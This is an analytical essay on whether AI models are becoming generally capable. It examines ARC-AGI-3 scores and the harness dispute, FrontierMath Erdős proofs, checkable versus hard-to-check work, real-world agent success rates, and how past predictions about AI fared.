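In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player isn't told the rules or the aim. Depending on the game, a player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. In tu93, for example, the player has to find a way through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games were really different, they asked whether a single program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions.

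Only 25 of the games are public. The 110 private ones are harder and use different mechanics, so training on the public games should help developers less than it did with the earlier tests. The foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models. Those games have to pass through the companies' servers, which creates a small risk of a leak.

The score depends on how many actions a model takes. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model gets roughly

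(h/a)²

with a cap for beating the human figure. Taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels also count for more, so finishing the first three of five levels as efficiently as a person earns only 40% for the game.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so the average person's score can be below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 50% may therefore already play about as well as an ordinary person.

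When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different launch scores because the foundation later revised them. Scores rose slowly at first and then very fast. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

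### The dispute over the harness

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long session instead of cutting off the beginning.

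| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained in July that the official test was unfair to its models. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it began dropping the oldest moves too. The model therefore had to work out the game again every turn. With the two memory settings turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

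The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI's figure is for the easier public games and Opus 5's is for the private ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found a similar mistake in much of the press coverage of Astra, including its own. Reporters had compared Astra's 99.9% on one harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the other.

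A sceptic can argue that a general system shouldn't need software tailored by its developer, and ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to pass on the Standard harness. But the adapter's memory settings were not built for these games, and Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer. He objects only to harnesses designed around the test, whose results can be very misleading. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another.

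The Standard score is therefore better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapter score is better for judging what Astra can do in normal use. The gap between them is also relevant to Karpathy's point about memory, because software-managed memory was enough to bring Astra close to a perfect score within a single session. The games don't test whether Astra could remember anything a week later.

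The adapter results also weaken the claim that models always need far more experience than people. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. But Astra starts with vastly more training than any person, and the score doesn't count how much it thinks between moves. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas testers earned less than $20 for each game they completed.

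### Unsolved problems in mathematics

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom's website lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 652 of them were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark for Epoch AI made up of 68 conjectures from the site. Bloom chose problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and whose solutions would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person found them.

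Each model got one attempt at each problem, which ended once it had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so no mathematician had to judge whether the argument was convincing. A separate program confirmed that the proof was of the original statement and that the model hadn't added extra assumptions.

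Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Each model had only one attempt per problem, so the difference could easily be luck. But when Epoch ran Astra again, with larger budgets and other changes, Astra solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four attempts.

Astra solved three more problems in these extra runs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000. Epoch also made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems without solving any.

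One of the extra solutions settled a problem Erdős had worked on since 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two groups have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 is an example, since its groups give every total from 0 to 15 exactly once. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In sets made by repeated doubling, like this one, the fraction is one half, and the best earlier construction lowered it to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some large enough set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

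Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Anyone can check a Lean proof, but it doesn't show how many attempts it took, what they cost or how much people helped. So there is good independent evidence that AI systems can solve such problems, but Epoch's own runs are a better guide to how often they succeed on a limited budget.

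These runs may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem with a proof that took 18 pages in English. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library didn't yet include a result the proof relied on.

The results rule out the sceptics' simplest claim, that models can only repeat answers they have seen, but models may still be recombining known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems, including those by people, often combine known techniques in a new way, and that experts may need time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea. But if "recombining" includes work that a leading mathematics journal would publish, it is not much of a limitation. The benchmark also doesn't test the ability to find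 a good question, which many mathematicians consider the harder part of their work.

### General ability or targeted training?

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both came out after ARC Prize had published the format of ARC-AGI-3, so their developers could have trained them on similar games, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize instead credited Opus 5's jump to stronger reasoning, and noted that the model had begun to translate games into algebra. Astra similarly wrote compact notes in its own notation. A model might learn this habit from practice games or invent it because notes were the only thing it could keep, so the habit is consistent with either explanation.

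The best evidence for targeted training comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them from playing that game. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell from the test what Anthropic trained on. Witness is also one person's benchmark, and the result may not apply to Astra.

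The mathematics results are some evidence for general ability. Astra did best on both ARC-AGI-3 and the Erdős problems, and practising puzzle games is unlikely to help anyone prove theorems about sets of numbers. But OpenAI could have trained Astra heavily for both. Responding to an earlier set of Astra's proofs, Marcus argued that mathematics provides right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited practice problems, unlike cancer research or most real-world decisions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. The same is true of ARC-AGI-3, where the game registers a win.

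To test the two explanations, researchers need a second set of games that developers know nothing about. Suppose they make two sets in different formats, check that people find them equally hard, and confirm that an older model scores 10% on both. They publish examples from one set and keep the other secret. If a new model a year later scores 60% on the published format and 55% on the secret one, most of the gain is general. If it scores only 15% on the secret format, most of the gain on the published one came from preparing for it. The researchers would need new secret games for each test, since a company could keep the ones it saw during testing.

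A cheaper option is to test existing models on the day a new benchmark comes out, before anyone can prepare. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 was nearly such a test, and every model scored below 1%. But the foundation had shown an early version the previous summer, and the harness discarded the reasoning of at least OpenAI's models, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to unfamiliarity. It would help to rerun the models released before March 2026 with their memory settings turned on. If they still scored close to zero, the later models must have gained something from training, and testing them on the secret set could show whether that gain carries over to other games.

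## Work whose results are hard to check

A program could check the results in both of Astra's most impressive tests, because puzzle games register a win and Lean confirms a proof. The strongest current form of the narrow view is that language models are improving quickly only where a program can verify the answer, and that progress in programming and mathematics tells us little about work such as managing people or choosing a research direction. This view is compatible with every data point on METR's chart.

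Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, but cautions that these mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of work. Bengio and colleagues likewise described the reasoning models of 2025 as a major advance, particularly on problems with easily verified answers.

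### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem once in 20 attempts. A developer has it try 100 times. A program tests each answer and finds about five that work. Training makes the steps in those five more likely and the steps in the others less likely. If the model then succeeds once in ten attempts, the next 100 attempts produce about ten successes to train on. Nobody has to read the answers, and a round can take only minutes.

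This works less well if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose it judges each attempt correctly with probability q and its errors are random. It then rewards good attempts with probability q and bad ones with probability 1 − q, so the difference that training has to detect shrinks from 1 to 2q − 1. The number of attempts needed to detect a difference in noisy data grows roughly as

1/(2q − 1)²

A grader that is right 70% of the time needs about six times as many attempts as a nearly perfect one, and one that is right 55% of the time needs about 100 times as many. Developers can run that many attempts if each takes a minute of computer time, but not if each means running a business for six months.

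Consistent grading errors are worse, because more attempts don't average them out. Suppose 5% of a model's business plans are good, 10% are bad but persuasive, and the grader approves both. Training makes both kinds more common but keeps their ratio the same. Once the grader approves every plan, one in three is good, up from one in 20. The same grader can't improve the model any further, because it can't detect what is wrong with the other two thirds.

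For some work, people don't even agree on what a good result is. Zvi's *AI #196* quotes Hendrycks as saying that Google's Gemini Neon is great at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper finds it very hard to get any model to write good prose and thinks Astra is by far the best. Rewarding models based on Hendrycks's opinions or Piper's would produce different writing. One way to deal with this is to train on human rankings, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but that rewards whatever raters like, and they can find a bad plan persuasive.

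However, models can still do badly at tasks that are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a machine has made a cup of coffee, yet METR (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes, compared with about two hours on METR's software tasks. A robot in a kitchen can't practise thousands of times overnight, as a coding model can. The sceptics' explanation is therefore more plausible if it says that models improve fastest where they can practise many times quickly and get reliable feedback.

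### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results on how well current models can help with AI research, including two tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models in one test designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

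But according to the same account, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two probably refer to different standards, since a design can be just about competent without being good enough for a busy researcher to build.

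The finding that none of the designs was useful is better evidence of how capable today's models are, while the change in rating is better evidence of the trend. Neither is very precise. If METR's staff would use only one in 20 designs from capable people outside the organisation, a set of ten would contain no useful ones about 60% of the time. And two verbal ratings a year apart don't show how much the designs improved, or whether they will keep improving.

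The philosophy test has a different weakness. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) evaluated it on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, and the November test appears to be similar. A model scored on agreement with human ratings loses marks whenever it disagrees, even if its judgement is better. Such a test can show that models are catching up with people but not that they have overtaken them.

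Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5.5 fits the results fairly well. The company writes in its *System Card* (2026) that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

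### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies' records of their own work offer another test, since nobody designed that work to be easy to score. OpenAI first published agents' success rates by task length in September 2026. Google released similar figures for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November using a revised method. OpenAI reports these rates for research tasks that agents complete on their own:

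| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents clearly improved a lot in seven months. But in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam emphasises that they remain far below the benchmark projections. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were more than 30 times too long for both companies. He adds that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the length of real tasks agents could complete by a factor of more than 100.

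His conclusion that progress on real work is slow depends heavily on the 80% bar. One can fit METR's logistic curve to the four success rates above by treating each range of task lengths as a single length near its middle, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. This gives the following rough horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
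| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon for real work grew nearly as fast as METR's recent horizons. At 80%, it hardly grew, because success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% horizons are also large extrapolations, since the shortest tasks in the calculation take two hours. If the slope had stayed at the average of the two months' slopes, both horizons would have doubled about every three and a half months. Naam's estimate for October uses an adjusted version of OpenAI's data and doesn't depend on this calculation, but the calculation shows how much the choice of success rate can affect the apparent trend.

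Requests that no agent could fulfil may help explain the flatter curve. If 15% of requests are impossible or too ambiguous, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Better models would complete more of the long tasks but still fail on those requests, even the short ones. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem and for faults in the agents' tools, and says his overall conclusions hardly change.

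An 80% success rate is still too low for many jobs, and Marcus points out that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. If a model had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same slope as in the earlier example (β = 0.6), its horizon would be about eight hours at 80% and only 12 minutes at 99%. Marcus's objection is compatible with a steep trend, because horizons at every success rate grow equally fast if the slope stays the same. But if the slope becomes flatter, as it may have at OpenAI, the horizons that matter for unsupervised work grow more slowly than the 50% horizon.

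### Do the two measures count the same thing?

Naam compares both measures at the same success rate, so the 80% bar doesn't explain the gap between them. But they differ in how they count time. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam notes that a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own specialists would need, this could account for as much as a factor of ten, which would leave a three- or fourfold gap, or about two doublings. Both measures also rely on guesswork for long tasks. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that took at least eight hours.

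METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. Tasks chosen this way will tend to show rapid progress, even if models are hardly improving at many other kinds of work. Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring also reduces the need for "sensible value judgments".

Company data have the opposite problem because researchers choose which jobs to give an agent. They may hand over harder jobs as models improve, which would make success rates rise more slowly than ability. But if researchers have learned to avoid the jobs that agents usually fail, success rates would rise even if the models didn't improve.

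How long real work takes a person may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. METR mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between models' success and how much the jobs paid. Pay should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs, and METR's researcher couldn't explain the result. If the same is true of real jobs generally, a time horizon for them is less meaningful than one for METR's tasks.

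Whether a program can check the result is only one of the things that affect agents' success. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If checking were all that mattered, the agents would probably have done better at coding than at monitoring. The monitoring tasks may have been more routine, or the code may have been part of a large system that the agents didn't know well.

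METR's time horizons and OpenAI's success rates both count only tasks that agents complete without human help. An agent that does nearly all of a task but needs one correction counts as a failure, though it may have saved its user an afternoon. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists their research and contributes little on its own, although there were signs that independent work would soon play a larger part. Success without help is therefore a poor measure of how useful agents are today, but a better measure of how close they are to running research without people, the possibility that most worries those who judge danger by the trend.

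### Research with no known answer

A program can test whether an experiment runs, but not whether it answers the research question well. To see whether agents can go beyond engineering, researchers could give them the questions behind unpublished papers and ask the papers' authors to judge the results. The test would need many papers, because an agent that produced acceptable research 30% of the time would fail two attempts in a row about half the time. The authors might also favor work that resembled their own.

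METR has studied the NanoGPT speedrun, an open-ended problem where the final result is a number. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR compared people with six AI models on this problem. METR interviewed two leading volunteers and estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed.

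Each model started from an already fast version from March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful retesting showed that their gains were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR defines a model's expenditure horizon as the budget at which it and a person achieve the same improvement, and above which the person is cheaper. The six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

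The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. He admired one of GPT-5.5's optimisations. These results are modest for a problem that can be scored with a stopwatch, so good feedback doesn't make research easy. But newer models made some progress where older ones had made none.

### A lag or a ceiling

People who expect general AI can reply that hard-to-check skills are improving too, but later than easily checked ones. METR's ratings of evaluation designs and the speedrun results both fit this view. Piper also says that Gemini Neon and a related model are the best available at running an experiment and analysing the results usefully. She says they suggested follow-ups she hadn't thought of. That is one user's opinion, but choosing what to investigate next is the kind of skill sceptics say models lack.

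The difficulty of checking this work could plausibly delay progress rather than permanently limit it. Models that reason better may become better graders, which would let developers train them on more kinds of work. Developers can also make some of this work easier to check. Piper, for example, gives a model the build-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asks it to predict what comes next, so that its answer can be compared with the real scene. But a grader that shares the model's blind spots will approve its persuasive mistakes, and many good scenes might look nothing like the original.

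Comparing the growth rates of the two kinds of horizon would help to settle this. Let g be the benchmark horizon divided by the horizon for real work, and let D_b and D_r be their doubling times in months. Each month, the logarithm of the gap, log₂ g, changes by

1/D_b − 1/D_r

If horizons for real work lag behind benchmark horizons by a fixed time, both double at the same rate and the ratio between them stays the same. A growing ratio doesn't imply a ceiling, however. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and horizons for real work double every five, the ratio doubles about every 13 months, even though agents are rapidly getting better at real work.

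Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI is about five doublings, or a delay of roughly 18 months at the benchmark's recent pace. The table starts from his estimate of 16 minutes in October 2026 and shows how the 80% horizon for real work would change in three cases. The slow case uses the 19-month doubling time from the rough calculation above.

| Assumption | October 2027 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant lag, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.7 hours | 8.5 hours |
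| Slow growth, doubling every 19 months | 25 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Ceiling, no further growth | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |

A year of data should therefore be enough to tell a constant lag from slow growth or a ceiling. Telling slow growth from a ceiling would take longer, because measurement errors could easily hide a nine-minute difference. Companies would also need to keep their methods the same and report on comparable tasks each month. OpenAI has already changed its method once, and the tasks measured will keep changing as researchers delegate different work, unless someone sets aside a fixed sample of tasks.

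METR has piloted a way to keep the task fixed. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measurement includes the help that people give models and the time they lose correcting them, which tests of agents working alone leave out.

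The pilot doesn't test the sceptics' claim directly, because a computer can time a script. Researchers could run the same experiment with a task such as designing an evaluation or planning a year of research. Experts would score the results without knowing which model each participant had used, and old entries mixed in with the new ones would show whether the experts' standards had changed. If each new model saved as much time on these tasks as on the script, or began to do so a year or two later, that would be strong evidence of a lag. If several generations kept speeding up the script but made no difference on these tasks, the sceptics' case for a ceiling would be much stronger.

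## How past predictions from each side turned out

Tests that could distinguish a temporary lag in AI's abilities from a lasting limit may take years, but many older predictions about AI can already be checked. Each side tends to quote the other's worst misses, so a fair comparison needs a selection rule. Each prediction below has a date, describes something an outsider could check, and comes from either a leading voice on one side or a group of forecasters. If someone made several predictions at once, all of them are included. These sets deserve more weight than single remarks, which often become famous only after they fail.

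### Predictions of a limit

In January 2022, LeCun told Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down. Fourteen months later, GPT-4 could answer correctly when asked what would happen to the object. Models also cope with other objects and surfaces, which counts against the possible reply that GPT-4 learned the answer from online discussion of LeCun's example. His broader claim, that models lack a reliable grasp of the physical world, doesn't depend on this example.

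In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), Marcus suggested that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 hardly improved on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, where a program that manipulated explicit symbols beat the best neural networks 3 to 1. He wanted hybrids of the two approaches and counted AlphaFold 2 as one, so he saw it as an example to follow.

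GPT-4 was evidence against Marcus's warning. METR's time horizon rose about sixfold from GPT-3.5, which dates from the month of his essay, to GPT-4 a year later. The warning fits the following period better, since OpenAI's figures suggest that the first stage of training hardly improved for almost three years after GPT-4. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim is still unresolved, but the essay also said that scaling might already be nearing its limits, and GPT-4 showed that it wasn't.

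Claims that AI progress was stalling appeared again after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. New Scientist reported that progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This* whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He argued that companies had stopped getting much from larger models and were now tuning them for particular tasks. Marcus told him that few companies found the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024.

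Some of the disappointment came from a misleading comparison. Obsolete asked the New Scientist reporter which benchmarks he had in mind, and one was HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The second gain looks smaller because GPT-5 could improve on GPT-4 by at most 33 points. The share of wrong answers fell threefold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and fivefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's figures at the time also showed no slowdown. Time horizons grew 33-fold in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, doubling every 6.7 months, and 27-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, doubling every 6.1 months.

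Thirteen months after GPT-5, Astra's horizon was about 11 times as long. Newport was wrong about what models could do on tests. Marcus's remark about usefulness is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $30.4 billion a year later. Customers wanted the 2025 models, though many may have been buying AI for the first time.

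### Predictions of rapid change

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus pointed out in his 2022 essay that no radiologist had been replaced. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so even a correct forecast about image analysis wouldn't have justified his advice.

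Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Six months later, this wasn't true of the software industry as a whole. That autumn, Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Even for Anthropic, whether he was right depends on which code is counted, since a model may write many lines that never reach a finished product.

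The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to how much faster programmers work. If programming consisted only of typing code, automating 90% of it could make programmers up to ten times as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. It also cites a METR trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

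Anthropic has made a bolder prediction, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise one with intermediate milestones would have been better. It also describes the prediction as unlikely to come true.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with milestones, in April 2025. In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

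The 65% is a rough figure that depends on how the predictions are averaged. It is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power. On METR's 80% horizon, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of one of the forecasting group's own projections and 0.66 times the pace of another, which the group had published with an error in the graph. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, estimated that events were only about a month behind at the end of September 2025, which would be roughly 83% of the predicted pace, though he was checking the easiest predictions. By contrast, a critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects measures with little connection to real-world capability.

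In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace the scenario predicted, and used 75% as a working figure. The increase from 65% in its earlier grading doesn't show that progress sped up, because the new grading left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The group judged the section on mid-2026 less accurate, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described. The largest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would get.

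Other sets of predictions have mixed records too. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

People who expect general AI have also erred by being too cautious. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built an influential forecast from trends in spending, chips and methods. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review by Scott Alexander, who found her estimates close on spending and chips but far too low on methods. She had assumed methods would become 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, methods would improve 3.7-fold at her rate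 and 243-fold at the real one.

### Forecasting panels

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from a panel with no stake in either view. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The panel expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so models made nearly four years of expected progress in one year. The panel also predicted 57.1% on a broad test of academic knowledge, and the result was 67.5%.

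The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave a 2.3% chance. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The 421 people who answered a survey by the group AI Digest, later analysed by Epoch AI, predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

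| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert's level is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
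| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI doesn't think the forecasters underestimated revenue because they misread the question. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but even someone who started from the correct one and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many of them doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training.

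### Benchmarks and effects

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists within five years | Too early; none replaced by 2022 | Effect |
| Steinhardt's panel, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Benchmark |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Text can't teach a model that objects move with a table | Wrong by March 2023 | Single ability |
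| Marcus, March 2022 | Scaling perhaps near diminishing returns | Wrong about the next model | Trend |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened | Benchmark |
| Marcus, December 2024 | AI will do fewer than 8 of 10 hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Open | Breadth |
| AI Digest's survey, for 2025 | Five benchmark scores | Two close, two higher, one lower | Benchmark |
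| The same survey | Revenue of $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Effect |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Too early for the industry | Effect |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Dated milestones for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Both |
| Newport, August 2025 | AI may be as good as it will get for a while | Horizon 11 times as long in 13 months | Trend |

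The table only partly supports the common view that AI beats forecasts on benchmarks while its effects on the world arrive late. Epoch AI quotes Patel's version of this view, in which models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The 2021 and 2022 panels' benchmark forecasts were far too low, but the 2025 forecasts were about right on average. Hinton and Amodei expected effects too soon, but revenue exceeded the forecasts in both the survey and *AI 2027*.

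The pattern of underestimating benchmarks and overestimating effects may also have more to do with who was forecasting. The worst underestimates of benchmarks came from panels, and the worst overestimates of effects came from enthusiasts. Forecasts from people who predicted both are more informative. The AI Futures Project was too optimistic about SWE-bench and slightly too cautious about revenue, the reverse of the pattern. Respondents to AI Digest's survey made the same two errors, although they also underestimated two other benchmarks.

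Forecasters who reason from what a model can do will tend to be wrong about effects that depend on institutions changing. Revenue can grow as soon as customers sign up, but replacing radiologists requires hospitals, insurers and regulators to change what they do. This narrower pattern fits better, though with so few cases it is only a guess. Revenue also shows what people will pay for AI, which may differ a good deal from how much work it does for them.

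### What a good record can show

A successful forecast favours one view of GPT-4 over the other only if the two views predicted different things. In terms of odds,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | general) / P(result | narrow)

Suppose someone who thinks language models are on the path to general AI gave a 60% chance of a model reaching a certain benchmark score, and a sceptic gave it 50%. If a model reaches the score, a person who thought the two views equally likely should move only to 6:5 in favour of the first, or about 55%. Results on more benchmarks add less evidence than independent tests would, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

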